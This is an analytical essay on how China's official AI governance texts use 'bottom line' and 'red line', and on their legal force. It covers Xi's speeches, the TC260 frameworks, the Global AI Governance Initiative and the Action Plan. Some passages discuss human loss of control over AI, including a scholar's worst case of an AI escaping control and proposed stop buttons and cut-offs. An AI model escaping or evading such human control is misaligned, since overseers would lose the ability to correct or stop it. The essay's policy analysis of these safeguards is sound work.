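# "Bottom line" and "red line" in China's official documents on AI governance

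## The documents and the bodies that issue them

China's leaders and regulators set out their positions on artificial intelligence in speeches, diplomatic proposals, laws and technical guidelines. The usual term for a limit in these texts is the "bottom line" (*dixian*, 底线), roughly a minimum to hold or a worst outcome to prevent. But several of China's most prominent AI scientists, some with government posts, have signed statements asking governments to agree on international "red lines" (*hongxian*, 红线), limits that nobody may cross.

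An international AI red line is a proposed agreement between states to prohibit a specific AI behaviour or use. A ban on giving AI control of nuclear weapons would qualify, but a promise to keep AI safe would not, because it doesn't specify what would break it. According to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, a US nonprofit that works on catastrophic risk from AI, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden publicly agreed in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. They did not make this agreement part of a treaty.

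Prominent scientists want such prohibitions. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin, founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023 with the Western researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Tsinghua AIR's *防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports that the series had reached its fifth meeting by April 2026. People close to the Chinese state are therefore explicitly asking for bans, while the state mostly commits to maintaining a minimum standard. This could be a disagreement about policy or only a difference in vocabulary. Judging which depends first on who wrote each text and what obligations it can impose.

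### Who speaks for China on AI

Xi ranks highest, as both China's president and general secretary of the Communist Party. On 18 October 2023 he announced the Global AI Governance Initiative ("the Initiative") in a keynote at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs answered questions about it the same day in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). In July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies ranks that speech among his most significant public interventions on AI. He made his fullest earlier remarks in study sessions of the Politburo, the Party's leadership body, and outsiders saw only summaries of them. Premier Li Qiang and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang have also spoken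 about AI to international audiences.

The Foreign Ministry takes these positions to other governments. China's UN ambassador spoke on AI in the Security Council in 2023. In June 2026 Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented a white paper on global governance and invited other countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new body in Shanghai (Zhao Jia, 2026, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*).

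The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main domestic regulator. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes it as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. The CAC also has a role in diplomacy. It published the Chinese text of the Initiative on its website, and in July 2026 it released an initiative on the global governance of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks rather than only answer questions.

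National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) is a standards body that works under the CAC's guidance. It issues the AI Safety Governance Frameworks with help from the national computer emergency response centre and many universities, laboratories and companies. Alibaba and Huawei appear in the acknowledgments of the 2025 edition.

Other ministries are involved where their work touches AI. The Ministry of Justice reviews draft regulations and bills for the State Council, China's cabinet, so it is involved in any rules that become binding. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning ministry, released an action plan on AI development cooperation in July 2026. Chinese institutions set up the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in February 2025 as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. CnAISDA, whose leaders include Yao,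 issued none of the texts compared here.

### What each kind of text can bind

Documents rank differently by political authority than by legal force. A leader's speech ranks first in authority but has no legal force, so no regulator can fine a company for ignoring it. Officials take direction from the speech, and firms use it to guess what officials will want next. Samm Sacks of New America, who attended the 2026 conference, wrote in DigiChina that the officials and academics on stage chose their words carefully and that companies would read those words as policy guidance. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected Xi's speech to lead to more testing of models before release, which would require separate rules. The Party centre and the State Council can also issue formal directives that oblige lower Party committees and governments to act, but a keynote to foreign guests is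 not such a directive.

A diplomatic initiative is a proposal to other states, as its verbs show. In the official English text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), China "would like to suggest" its points and calls on all countries to cooperate. The Chinese text, *全球人工智能治理倡议* (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2023), is slightly firmer in one place, where it has 我们重申 ("we reiterate") instead of "we call on". Neither version creates an obligation, even for China, and neither does the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 ("the Action Plan").

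The National People's Congress and its standing committee pass laws, the State Council issues administrative regulations, and bodies such as the CAC issue departmental rules, which rank below both. All three are binding, and companies operating in China face penalties if they don't comply. The best-known binding rules on AI are the CAC's rules on generative systems. Sheehan and Singer judge that control over politically sensitive content has been the main reason for the binding rules so far, with privacy, discrimination and labour as secondary concerns. After the 2025 framework appeared, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observed that the CAC had not rushed to issue new binding rules since those on generative AI, and was maintaining its influence through TC260's yearly updates.

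Those updates are voluntary technical guidance, the lowest rank of the four, but they still matter in practice. In an interview with state television, available through the overseas Chinese site 华侨网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng compared the latest framework to a ruler, since it is not mandatory but regulators can measure companies against it. Parts of a framework can also become rules. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 published its first framework in September 2024 and, four months later, a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. By October 2025 some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force. Ten days after the second framework came out, TC260 was recruiting organisations to draft a formal standard from that framework's risk-grading scheme. Sheehan and Singer conclude from this record that the frameworks are meant more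 for Chinese ministries and developers than for foreign governments, despite their official English translations.

None of the four could create an international red line by itself. A Chinese law can forbid something inside China, and an initiative can propose a ban to other states, but only a treaty or comparable agreement can bind several states.

### The main texts, October 2023 to September 2026

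| Date | Text | Issued by | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2023 | The Initiative | Xi, then the Foreign Ministry and the CAC | Diplomatic proposal |
| 9 September 2024 | Framework 1.0 | TC260 | Voluntary guidance |
| 26 July 2025 | The Action Plan | World AI Conference, Shanghai | Diplomatic proposal |
| 15 September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | TC260 | Voluntary guidance |
| 17 July 2026 | Xi's speech at the World AI Conference | Xi | Political authority only |
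| 14 September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | TC260 | Voluntary guidance |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) has the stated purpose of implementing the Initiative. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice that the state news agency took from the CAC's social media account, links all three frameworks to the Initiative. The Action Plan has a less usual origin, since Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) names the conference itself as the body that released it.

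News reports and advocacy often treat sources of different rank as equal. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) credits Framework 3.0 to "the Chinese government". MIRI lists a passage from the same framework alongside statements by Xi and the premier. Both passages are real, but a warning from a standards committee commits China's leadership to much less than one from the president does.

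### Loss of control

Loss of control (*shikong*, 失控) is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. TC260 was using the term before Chinese scholars had agreed on what it meant for AI. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)*, published in December 2025 by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), found no established definition in the Chinese literature and proposed one that covers two cases. In the first, the system fails to operate according to the objectives humans intended. In the second, humans cannot effectively oversee the system and intervene. The first case is looser, since it would cover a system that pursues the wrong goal while its operators can still switch it off.

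Framework 2.0 also uses *shikong* (loss of control) in an entry on knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The danger there is that extremists obtain such knowledge through AI, which is misuse by people. A count of *shikong* in the frameworks would not separate this use from the word's other use.

### Set phrases as evidence

Comparing official Chinese texts word by word is worthwhile because of how officials produce them. The Party calls its fixed formulations *tifa* (提法), and the US research organisation RAND describes them as a channel through which the Party sends policy directives to the bureaucracy that has to carry them out. Drafters do not choose them freely. The China Media Project (2012), which studies Chinese political language, notes that certain statements in the Party's five-yearly congress reports come out of long deliberation and internal debate, so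 even a subtle change can signal a political one. Zhao Shukai explains in *Ghostwriters of Reform* that the institution is responsible for an official document, and the person who drafts it writes in someone else's name.

The 2026 texts are an example of this copying. In his July speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) called for a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, and for building a firm safety bottom line (筑牢安全底线), preventing abuse, and always keeping AI under human control. Two months later, clause 1.5 of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) repeated that passage character for character. The first sentence of the framework's preface and much of its clause on international cooperation also come from the speech, and the preface presents the framework as a search for answers to the four "questions of the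 times" that Xi had posed in Shanghai. This shows that the speech influenced the bureaucracy. It also means that the two texts are not independent evidence, so the appearance of the human control formula in both reflects a single decision.

Phrases can appear in lower-ranking bodies' documents before they appear in leaders' speeches. Framework 2.0 included "preventing loss of control" (防范失控) in September 2025, ten months before the speech that Arcesati identifies as Xi's first known mention of loss of control in AI specifically. This order does not prove that Xi's drafters borrowed from TC260, but it does show that a concern a technical committee backed in one year had the president's backing the next. Close reading is a good way to catch such changes.

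The documents need to be read closely in Chinese. The official translators rendered 筑牢安全底线 in Xi's speech as "strengthen the line of security", so someone searching the English text for "bottom line" would find nothing and might conclude that Xi had dropped the term.

The method has weaknesses that better translation will not fix. An analyst has to decide which phrases to look for, a choice that China Media Project (2022) treats as crucial in reading Party texts, and counts of poorly chosen phrases reveal little. The meaning of a phrase can also shift. Arcesati points out that "controllable" (可控) has long been common in Chinese AI policy and may refer to political control, to cybersecurity or to a preference for domestic technology. Its presence does not show that the writer was thinking of humans losing control of AI.

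The absence of a phrase is even harder to interpret. Departments negotiate the text of an official document, often against a deadline, and according to Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy, the drafters remove the points on which departments cannot agree. A phrase may therefore be missing because nobody cared about the subject, or because several ministries cared a great deal and wanted different things. The subject may also have moved to another part of the document. In Framework 2.0, as Tsinghua CISS quotes it, the principle on preventing loss of control included a warning about risks to the survival and development of humanity. Framework 3.0 drops the warning from that principle but still covers the subject elsewhere. Clause 1.1 lists risks to human survival among those that call for prompt action, and the introduction to the same chapter urges research into shared norms for catastrophic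 AI risks.

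## What "bottom line" and "red line" mean in Chinese political language

*Dixian* ("bottom line") means a floor. It does not mean net profit or the point that matters most, as the English phrase does in business talk. *Hongxian* ("red line") means a limit on what people may do. A law often sets that limit, or a leader declares it to another country.

A bottom line is roughly a condition that officials want to preserve, and a red line rules out acts that would endanger it, though usage is looser in practice. Officials often use the two words side by side. For example, the stated purpose of a consultation draft on China's best farmland is to hold the red line protecting permanent basic farmland and the bottom line of national food security (守住永久基本农田保护红线和国家粮食安全底线). Food security is a condition of the whole country, and a drought or a trade embargo could ruin it without anyone breaking a rule.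 The farmland red line limits what people do with particular fields, so an inspector can tell whether somebody has broken it.

### Bottom-line thinking

Bottom-line thinking (*dixian siwei*, 底线思维) is a Party maxim of preparing for the worst case while working for the best. In February 2021 Xi told a Party meeting to start from the worst case, prepare as fully as possible and strive for the best result, according to a People's Daily compilation of his remarks that Huanqiu carried that year. The maxim is a planning method and does not prohibit anything. An official who follows it works out what could go wrong, prepares for that, and carries on with the project.

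Party writers trace bottom-line thinking to Mao Zedong. Kong Cuiping of Nanjing University writes in *论毛泽东对底线思维的探索与思考* (2022) that Mao based policy on the worst possibility while staying confident of eventual success. By 2013 Xi was arguing for such caution, warning at that year's national legislative sessions that the stronger China grew, the more resistance and outside risk it would meet.

The most prominent occasion for the maxim was a seminar on bottom-line thinking and major risks at the Central Party School on 21 January 2019, attended by provincial and ministerial leaders and the whole Politburo Standing Committee. According to Xinhua's *Improve Prevention and Control Capabilities, Focus on Preventing and Resolving Major Risks*, Xi discussed risks in politics, ideology, the economy, science and technology, society, the external environment and the Party itself. He told his audience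 to watch for "black swans" (shocks that nobody foresees) and "grey rhinos" (large, visible dangers that people ignore). He also called preventing major risks a political duty of Party committees, governments and leading officials at every level.

Xi mentioned AI under science and technology. He wanted an early-warning and monitoring system for technological security, and faster legislation on AI, gene editing, medical diagnostics, self-driving cars, drones and service robots. In Xinhua's summary, he did not name anything that an AI system must never do.

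The Party then taught the maxim to its members. By April 2019 the Party propaganda office at Shanghai Jiao Tong University had prepared a study pack on the speech, with questions about where the major risks lay and what leading officials should do about them. In August 2020 the Party's history and literature institute published a collection of 404 passages from Xi's remarks on risk, drawn from more than 180 documents. Anyone who drafted policy on a risky technology after that would have known the phrase.

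Bottom-line thinking was in AI policy by September 2021, when a national expert committee on AI governance issued the *Ethical Norms for New Generation AI*, which the Ministry of Science and Technology published on its website. Article 8 calls for stronger bottom-line thinking and risk awareness (增强底线思维和风险意识). It then lists the work this involves: studying potential risks, monitoring and assessing them, setting up early warning, and improving the capacity to handle ethical risks.

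Article 8 is in the chapter on managing AI, which the committee defined as strategic planning, allocating resources, supervision, and making and carrying out policies, laws and technical standards. Bottom-line thinking is therefore a requirement for the people who govern AI. The chapters for developers, suppliers and users do not mention it.

Other parts of the Norms are closer to limits on AI itself. Article 3 gives people the right to refuse an AI service, to leave an interaction and to halt a system at any time. It also contains the human control formula, which appeared in the Initiative two years later. Article 20 forbids people to use AI for illegal activities or to endanger national security, public safety or workplace safety. The committee did not call any of these provisions a red line, and it attached no penalties to them.

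### The farmland red line

China's best-known domestic red line is 1.8 billion *mu* (about 120 million hectares) of farmland. In December 2020 Xi told a conference on rural work to defend this line to the death (严防死守) and to take hard measures "with teeth".

The planning target is now slightly higher, at a minimum of 1.865 billion *mu*, according to opinions that the central Party and government offices issued in September 2024 and Xinhua published. At least 1.546 billion *mu* of that (103 million hectares) must be permanent basic farmland, which has stricter protection. Harbin's share of this smaller target is 27.85 million *mu*. Natural resources ministry officials, explaining the 2025 rules, said local governments have assigned their whole share to individual plots and entered them on a map. An official can therefore look up whether a field is inside the line.

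The Land Administration Law strictly limits the conversion of agricultural land to building land and requires land users to follow the land-use plan. The 2024 opinions also call for preventing permanent basic farmland from shifting to uses other than grain. The consultation draft on permanent basic farmland requires every organisation and individual to protect this land and allows them to report violations.

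Officials are held responsible for maintaining the total area of farmland. The draft Farmland Protection and Quality Improvement Law, prepared for its second reading in April 2026, would make each province's leaders the first people responsible for its farmland. Some consequences for officials are already in use. *胸怀“国之大者”严守耕地红线* (2024), an account of land management in Harbin, lists accountability for life and a "one-vote veto", which means that a serious failure on farmland overrides an official's good results elsewhere. The city reported no vetoes for 2023. For people outside government, Article 342 of the Criminal Law allows up to five years in prison for illegally occupying farmland and destroying a large amount of it.

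The red line for farmland is a specific number, so anyone with reliable land survey data can check a claim that China has held it. Xinhua's *China Firmly Upholds Red Line for Farmland Protection* (2025) reports that the natural resources minister made this claim in September 2025.

Even this line has exceptions. The law already allowed major national projects to take permanent basic farmland after a strict approval process. The ministry's officials complained that the system was otherwise too rigid, with no adequate rules for replacing plots that were scattered, poor or damaged by nature. According to *Rules to balance farmland protections, food security* (Li, 2025), new measures in force since 1 October 2025 allow some adjustments and give local authorities some autonomy, while keeping the national minimum of 103 million hectares. So the right authority can move a *hongxian* by a known procedure,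 but crossing it without permission is an offence.

Ecological red lines are also drawn on maps, so the threshold for a builder is the edge of the protected area. Article 29 of the Environmental Protection Law, as revised in 2014, requires the state to draw ecological protection red lines around important, sensitive or fragile ecological areas and to protect them strictly. Planners draw the red lines together with the boundaries for permanent basic farmland and urban growth, and call the combination "three zones and three lines" (三区三线).

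### The red lines Xi put to Biden

Diplomatic red lines are much less precise. When Xi met Biden in Lima on 16 November 2024, he listed four: the Taiwan question, democracy and human rights, China's path and system, and China's right to development. The Chinese report by Xinhua's Han and Yang uses the phrase 4条红线，不容挑战, and the official English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), likewise refers to four red lines that "must not be challenged". Xi and Biden also reached an understanding on AI and nuclear weapons at the meeting, but Xi did not include it among his red lines.

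Xi had already set out the four red lines when he met Biden in Bali in 2022, according to *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking China's "Four Red Lines" and Its Warning to Trump* interprets the repetition as an attempt to set terms for the next US administration.

All four are subjects rather than specific acts, such as selling arms to Taiwan or banning chip exports. Xi gave some guidance on Taiwan in Lima, where he asked the United States to oppose independence unequivocally and support peaceful reunification. But he did not specify how large an arms sale or how senior a visitor would cross the line.

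At their meeting near San Francisco in November 2023, Xi told Biden that suppressing Chinese technology deprived the Chinese people of their right to development, according to Xinhua's Liu and Tan. By his account, the United States was already crossing a red line he had declared the year before. He asked Washington to lift its sanctions, but the published accounts of the two meetings include no specific penalty for crossing the line. This vagueness is probably useful to China, because the other side has to guess how far it can go and Beijing can decide case by case whether to respond.

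### Four questions to ask of any official line

The farmland limit and the Lima list are both red lines, but only the farmland limit is specific enough for an outsider to judge whether a given act violates it. Their differences suggest four questions to ask about any red line or bottom line: what conduct it prohibits, where the threshold is, whom it binds, and what happens after a breach.

| | Farmland red line | The four red lines of Lima | "Hold the safety bottom line" on AI |
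|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Taking farmland for other uses without permission | Challenging China on four subjects; few specific acts | None |
| Threshold | 1.8 billion *mu* nationally, and mapped plots | Unstated | Unstated |
| Whom it binds | Land users and officials, up to provincial leaders | The United States | Unstated |
| Breach | Career penalties for officials, prison for serious offenders | Unstated | Unstated |

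The last column covers only the phrase itself, but the context of the phrase can fill some of the gaps. In his July 2026 speech, Xi put the phrase beside the human control formula, so losing control of AI would presumably count as falling below the line.

Tsinghua CISS's glossary of AI risk terms treats loss of control as anything short of control, so somebody first has to decide how much control is enough. The glossary offers two tests from international law, developed for states that back armed groups. A state has "overall control" of a group if it funds, trains or equips the group and also helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state directly ordered the particular acts in question.

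The two tests could give opposite results for the same AI system. Suppose a company sets an AI agent a goal, gives it tools and supervises the project, but lets it choose each step. The company would plausibly have overall control but not effective control. A rule that AI must stay under human control would then permit this arrangement under the overall control test and forbid it under the effective control test.

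A speech can leave a line's threshold to a technical standard lower in the hierarchy of documents, so a missing answer is not necessarily evasion. Xi's 1.8 billion *mu* would also be only a slogan without the plans, maps and penalties that other people wrote. If no lower document gives a threshold either, the line doesn't have one.

Unlike a prohibition between states, bottom-line thinking does not need all four answers. It is meant to make officials prepare, and they can prepare for an AI disaster without agreeing on the exact point at which it would begin.

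### What one Party School scholar would put in the bottom line

The most detailed attempt to spell out what the phrase means comes from Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. In *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance*, Weng (2025) applies bottom-line thinking to what he calls AI's "Chernobyl". His worst case is an AI that escapes human control and makes society's values, technology and social order collapse together. He wants designers to treat such scenarios as certain to happen, however improbable they are. The article is academic work, not Party policy, but it shows what a writer trained in the Party's vocabulary thinks a safety bottom line should contain.

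Weng criticizes ordinary risk management for covering only how a danger develops and the harm that results. He wants regulators to first examine who or what creates the risk, and to keep tracking the damage after an accident is over, since harm can continue. He derives three criteria from this expanded sequence.

The transparency criterion addresses the difficulty of assigning blame. If a medical AI recommends the wrong treatment, the data supplier, the engineers and the hospital may share the fault, and assigning blame cannot undo a catastrophe. Weng therefore wants independent auditors who can trace a system's decisions without publishing its source code. Weng also wants systems to show users what they are about to do and why, and to keep records of their data from collection to deletion.

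The article comes closest to a limit in the farmland sense when it discusses prevention. Weng defines a safety threshold as the critical point in a particular system's development up to which humans can still control its risks. He does not give it a value, because he thinks a fixed threshold would either hold technology back needlessly or stop protecting people when conditions changed. He says operators should keep adjusting it based on the system's internal state, surroundings and past incidents, explain each change to outside reviewers, and show users the current safety level.

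He pairs this movable threshold with some strict measures. Important systems would have a physical cut-off that works independently of the algorithm. Models that can write code on their own would face monthly audits, and robot makers would pay a deposit in proportion to the most damage their machines could do. Developers would be liable for life for extreme risks. Any region that detected an extreme danger could force similar systems worldwide to freeze specific functions until they passed a safety assessment. Essential services would keep a simple offline version, so a city could still supply water and power if its main AI failed.

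The blocking criterion is about harm passing to later generations. Weng applies it to AI's electricity use, the future misuse of biometric data that companies collect now, and the loss of human work. His remedies include an energy tax that rises with consumption and a minimum proportion of human teachers in kindergartens.

Weng's scheme does much better on the four questions than the official phrase. He specifies duties, puts them mainly on developers and proposes consequences. The threshold is still the weak point, because the company running a system would have a large say in where the system's limit was on a given day. He also does not explain which authority could order a freeze on other countries' systems. The scheme's breadth would also make it harder to turn into an international agreement, because a bottom line that covers both human extinction and kindergarten staffing gives negotiators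 little idea of what to settle first.

### Are the two words interchangeable?

There is good evidence, some of it from the Foreign Ministry, that Chinese speakers use *dixian* ("bottom line") and *hongxian* ("red line") as synonyms. If they do, the contrast between the state's bottom line and the scientists' red lines might be only a matter of style.

In San Francisco in 2023, Xi told Biden that China had 必须坚守的底线, literally "bottom lines that it must hold". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs officially translated this as "red lines that must not be crossed", so people reading only the English would not know that Xi had said *dixian* (底线, "bottom line"). A year later in Lima, he warned against challenging 红线、底线 ("red lines and bottom lines"), then listed four red lines and no separate bottom lines. The ministry translated the pair as "red lines and paramount principles".

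The two terms overlap in domestic usage too. The consultation draft on farmland uses the same verb, 守住 ("hold"), for both the red line and the bottom line. China's most famous red line, 1.8 billion *mu* of farmland, is a minimum. Weng, writing about AI, says his worst-case measures draw an uncrossable bottom line (不可逾越的底线), which is as strict as any red line.

So when *dixian* refers to a limit on somebody's conduct, "red line" can be a fair translation. But bottom-line thinking is a habit of planning for bad outcomes, and none of these texts uses *hongxian* for that. Nor do they use it for a bottom line that is a general condition, such as food security, because such a condition does not specify which act to avoid.

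Some specialists in AI governance distinguish between the two ideas. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), an English-language report from Fudan University, describes security risks as a "bottom-line issue" for the international community and recommends "drawing clear red lines" on security as a next step for governments. In this usage, countries can agree that AI safety is a bottom line before they have drawn any red lines.

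The word *dixian* ("bottom line") in an official AI document is weak evidence about whether the state accepts prohibitions. It functions as a red line if the drafters attach it to a specific act, a threshold and a consequence, and even a *hongxian* ("red line") with none of these is closer to a warning.

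## Human control in China's diplomatic texts, 2023 to 2026

China has addressed three major texts on AI governance to the rest of the world since 2023: the Initiative, the Action Plan and Xi's speech in Shanghai. *Hongxian* ("red line") appears in none of the Chinese versions, and *dixian* ("bottom line") appears once, in Xi's speech. The closest thing to a limit on AI itself is the human control formula, which is in the Initiative and the speech but not in the Action Plan.

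Chinese diplomats used "bottom line" when discussing AI at the UN over the same period, so the term was available for the Initiative and the Action Plan.

### The Initiative

The Initiative has a short preamble and eleven points. The human control formula is in the fifth point, in a sentence about research and development entities (研发主体), presumably the companies, laboratories and universities that build AI. In the Chinese text, they are to make AI more explainable and predictable, improve their data, ensure that AI always remains under human control, and build technology that people can audit, supervise, trace and trust.

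The sentence therefore places the duty on those who build AI, not on a hospital or ministry that only uses an AI system or a government that fails to regulate one. It also lists control as one engineering goal among several, alongside accurate data. It does not give control priority over the other goals, although "always" (始终) is the strictest word in the sentence.

The same point proposes a system for testing and assessing AI by risk level (风险等级测试评估体系), with different management for different categories and levels. This could eventually produce a red line if governments agreed on a level of risk at which nobody may build or release a system. But the text does not list the levels or specify what should happen at the highest one.

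The bluntest language in the Initiative is about people and governments. China "opposes" (反对) four kinds of conduct:

- using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation and interfere in other countries' affairs
- drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' AI development
- using technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to create barriers and disrupt the AI supply chain
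- stealing, altering, leaking or otherwise illegally collecting and using personal information

All four are human actions that do not depend on an AI system misbehaving. The items on exclusive groups and supply chains are recognisable complaints about US technology policy, including chip export controls, though China does not name the United States. They resemble the red lines Xi gave Biden in Lima more than a limit on AI. China's opposition is also weaker than a prohibition, since it attaches no duty or penalty to any of the four.

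The official English translation is close to the Chinese on human control and looser on what China opposes.

| Chinese | Literal meaning | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 | ensure that AI is always under human control | "ensure that AI always remains under human control" |
| 利用人工智能技术优势操纵舆论 | use an advantage in AI technology to manipulate public opinion | "using AI technologies for the purposes of manipulating public opinion" |
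| 恶意阻挠他国人工智能发展 | maliciously obstruct other countries' AI development | "obstruct other countries from developing AI" |
| 恶意阻断全球人工智能供应链 | maliciously cut the global AI supply chain | "disrupting the global AI supply chain" |

In Chinese, the item on public opinion is about countries that exploit their lead in AI, and the items on obstruction cover only malicious conduct. The version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs drops both qualifications, so it covers more. A US official could argue that export controls are defensive and so fall outside the Chinese wording, though Beijing would probably disagree.

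The Initiative also states that every country, whatever its size, strength or social system, has an equal right to develop and use AI (平等发展和利用人工智能的权利), which would affect any negotiation over red lines. A ban that applied to every country would be compatible with this right, but an arrangement like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five nuclear powers and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons, would be much harder to reconcile with it.

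China also wants countries to proceed by consensus (协商一致), gradually, and with full respect for differences in national policy. In 2026, Xi used the same Chinese term to describe how the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-backed resolution on AI, where it meant that no country objected strongly enough to force a vote. If states negotiated red lines on this basis, one reluctant government could delay an agreement for years.

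The last of the eleven points includes a carefully worded statement that China actively supports discussing, within the UN framework, the establishment of a new international institution to govern AI (在联合国框架下讨论成立). The institution would coordinate on major questions of AI development, security and governance. The proposal does not include powers to inspect laboratories or punish violations, which a red line would probably need.

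Two years later, in November 2025, China submitted the Initiative in Chinese to a panel of the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development (UNCTAD, *Contribution by China*, 2025).

### Zhang Jun's stop button

China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, was more specific three months before the Initiative. On 18 July 2023, he told the Security Council at its first debate on AI that safety was a bottom line that must be held (安全是必须守住的底线), according to the UN's Chinese record of the meeting.

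He said this meant that countries should ensure that no risks arise beyond human control and that machines do not kill people autonomously (机器自主杀人). They should also test and evaluate AI throughout its life cycle so that people can press the stop button at critical moments (在关键时刻人类有能力摁下停止键). He wanted leading technology companies to make clear who is responsible, set up accountability mechanisms, and avoid developing or using technologies that might have serious negative consequences.

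Both English versions of Zhang's remarks keep "bottom line", but they translate the button differently. *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, published by China's UN mission, uses "stop button", which is what the Chinese means. The UN Security Council's English record, *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023), uses "pause button". A rule based on the UN's translation would be weaker, because a system that people can only pause might be free to start again.

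Zhang's remarks answer the four questions about conduct, threshold, addressee and consequence more clearly than the phrase "safety bottom line" alone. Autonomous killing is a specific act, and an inspector could test whether a stop button works. Leading companies are a recognisable group, although he did not name them. His remarks are weakest on consequence, because he left accountability to the companies themselves.

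He presented these points as preliminary observations (初步看法) and did not propose a treaty. He also asked countries to avoid abusing AI weapons systems, which assumes they will have some, so he objected to autonomous killing but not to military AI in general.

Ecuador and Mozambique went further than China. Ecuador asked for a legally binding international framework and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons wherever humans could not sufficiently control them. Mozambique proposed that states negotiate a treaty on the use of AI once there was credible evidence that it posed an existential risk. Russia opposed any supranational body to oversee AI. Zhang took a position between these, proposing that the UN have the central coordinating role and that countries work towards "guiding principles" (指导性原则), while leaving each country free to build a system suited to its own conditions.

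The Initiative that Xi announced in October 2023 does not mention a bottom line, a stop button or machines killing on their own. It calls on countries, especially major ones, to take a "prudent and responsible attitude" (慎重负责的态度) toward military AI. It retains Zhang's concern about risks beyond human control in its human control formula.

The change may reflect the audience. Zhang was speaking to a body responsible for peace and security, where worst cases are a natural subject, whereas the Initiative also covers climate change, discrimination and help for developing countries. Rank may also have mattered. An initiative from the president commits China more than an ambassador's preliminary observations do, so its drafters had more reason to avoid specifics. Neither reason would mean that China had changed its mind about safety between July and October.

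### The Action Plan

The Action Plan of July 2025 is longer than the Initiative but contains even less language that could serve as a limit. The full Chinese text, which Huanqiu republished from Xinhua, does not contain the terms 底线 ("bottom line"), 红线 ("red line"), 反对 ("oppose"), 禁止 ("prohibit") or 失控 ("loss of control").

The human control formula is also missing. The closest terms are "controllability" (可控性), which the preamble lists among the qualities AI development should have, and "safe and controllable" (安全可控), one of six principles China asks everyone to follow. As Arcesati warned, these terms can refer to several kinds of control, including political control.

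Neither the Chinese text nor the official English translation of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) uses "bottom line" or "red line", so this time the translators did not omit either term.

Most of the plan is about spreading AI. Its thirteen points start with seizing opportunities, encouraging innovation and bringing AI into industry, and safety governance is the tenth. The word "threshold" (门槛) occurs once, in the sense of a barrier to entry, where the plan proposes lowering the thresholds to innovation and use.

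The tenth point asks countries to:

- assess AI risks in good time and prepare targeted responses
- build a safety governance framework that has broad agreement
- explore managing AI by category and level, and set up a system of risk tests
- share information about threats and develop emergency response
- improve data security, and make AI more interpretable and transparent
- explore ways to trace AI services, so as to prevent misuse and abuse

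These are sensible measures, and some would help anyone enforcing a red line. A country needs tests to tell whether a model has crossed a limit, and shared information to learn about an incident abroad. But every item describes preparation, and none identifies a test result that would oblige a developer to stop.

The 2023 Initiative proposed to carry out (实施) management by category and level, while the Action Plan proposes to explore (探索) it. The weaker verb may reflect how little countries had agreed on in the meantime, or a wish to include as many of them as possible.

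The text also addresses safety outside its tenth point, calling for public bodies to regularly assess the AI systems they use in services such as health and transport. It suggests that leading AI countries could help developing ones by building platforms for mutual recognition of safety assessments (安全测评互认平台). This proposal is modest and is listed among training courses and joint laboratories, but an international red line would need something like it, because governments would have to trust test results from one another's laboratories before they could agree that a model had failed.

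The closest the plan comes to a restriction is in its point on open source, where China calls for an open flow of "non-sensitive" technology resources (非敏感技术资源). This implies that some technology is too sensitive to share freely. The plan does not define "non-sensitive", so each country can decide what to hold back.

China still cared about human control in 2025. At the conference that released the plan, Premier Li Qiang said that technology must remain a tool that humans harness and control, LINE Today reported. The plan also leaves out the complaints about exclusive groups and coercive measures, though Beijing had not withdrawn them. It was apparently meant to list things for countries to do together and to leave out almost everything negative, whether about safety or the United States.

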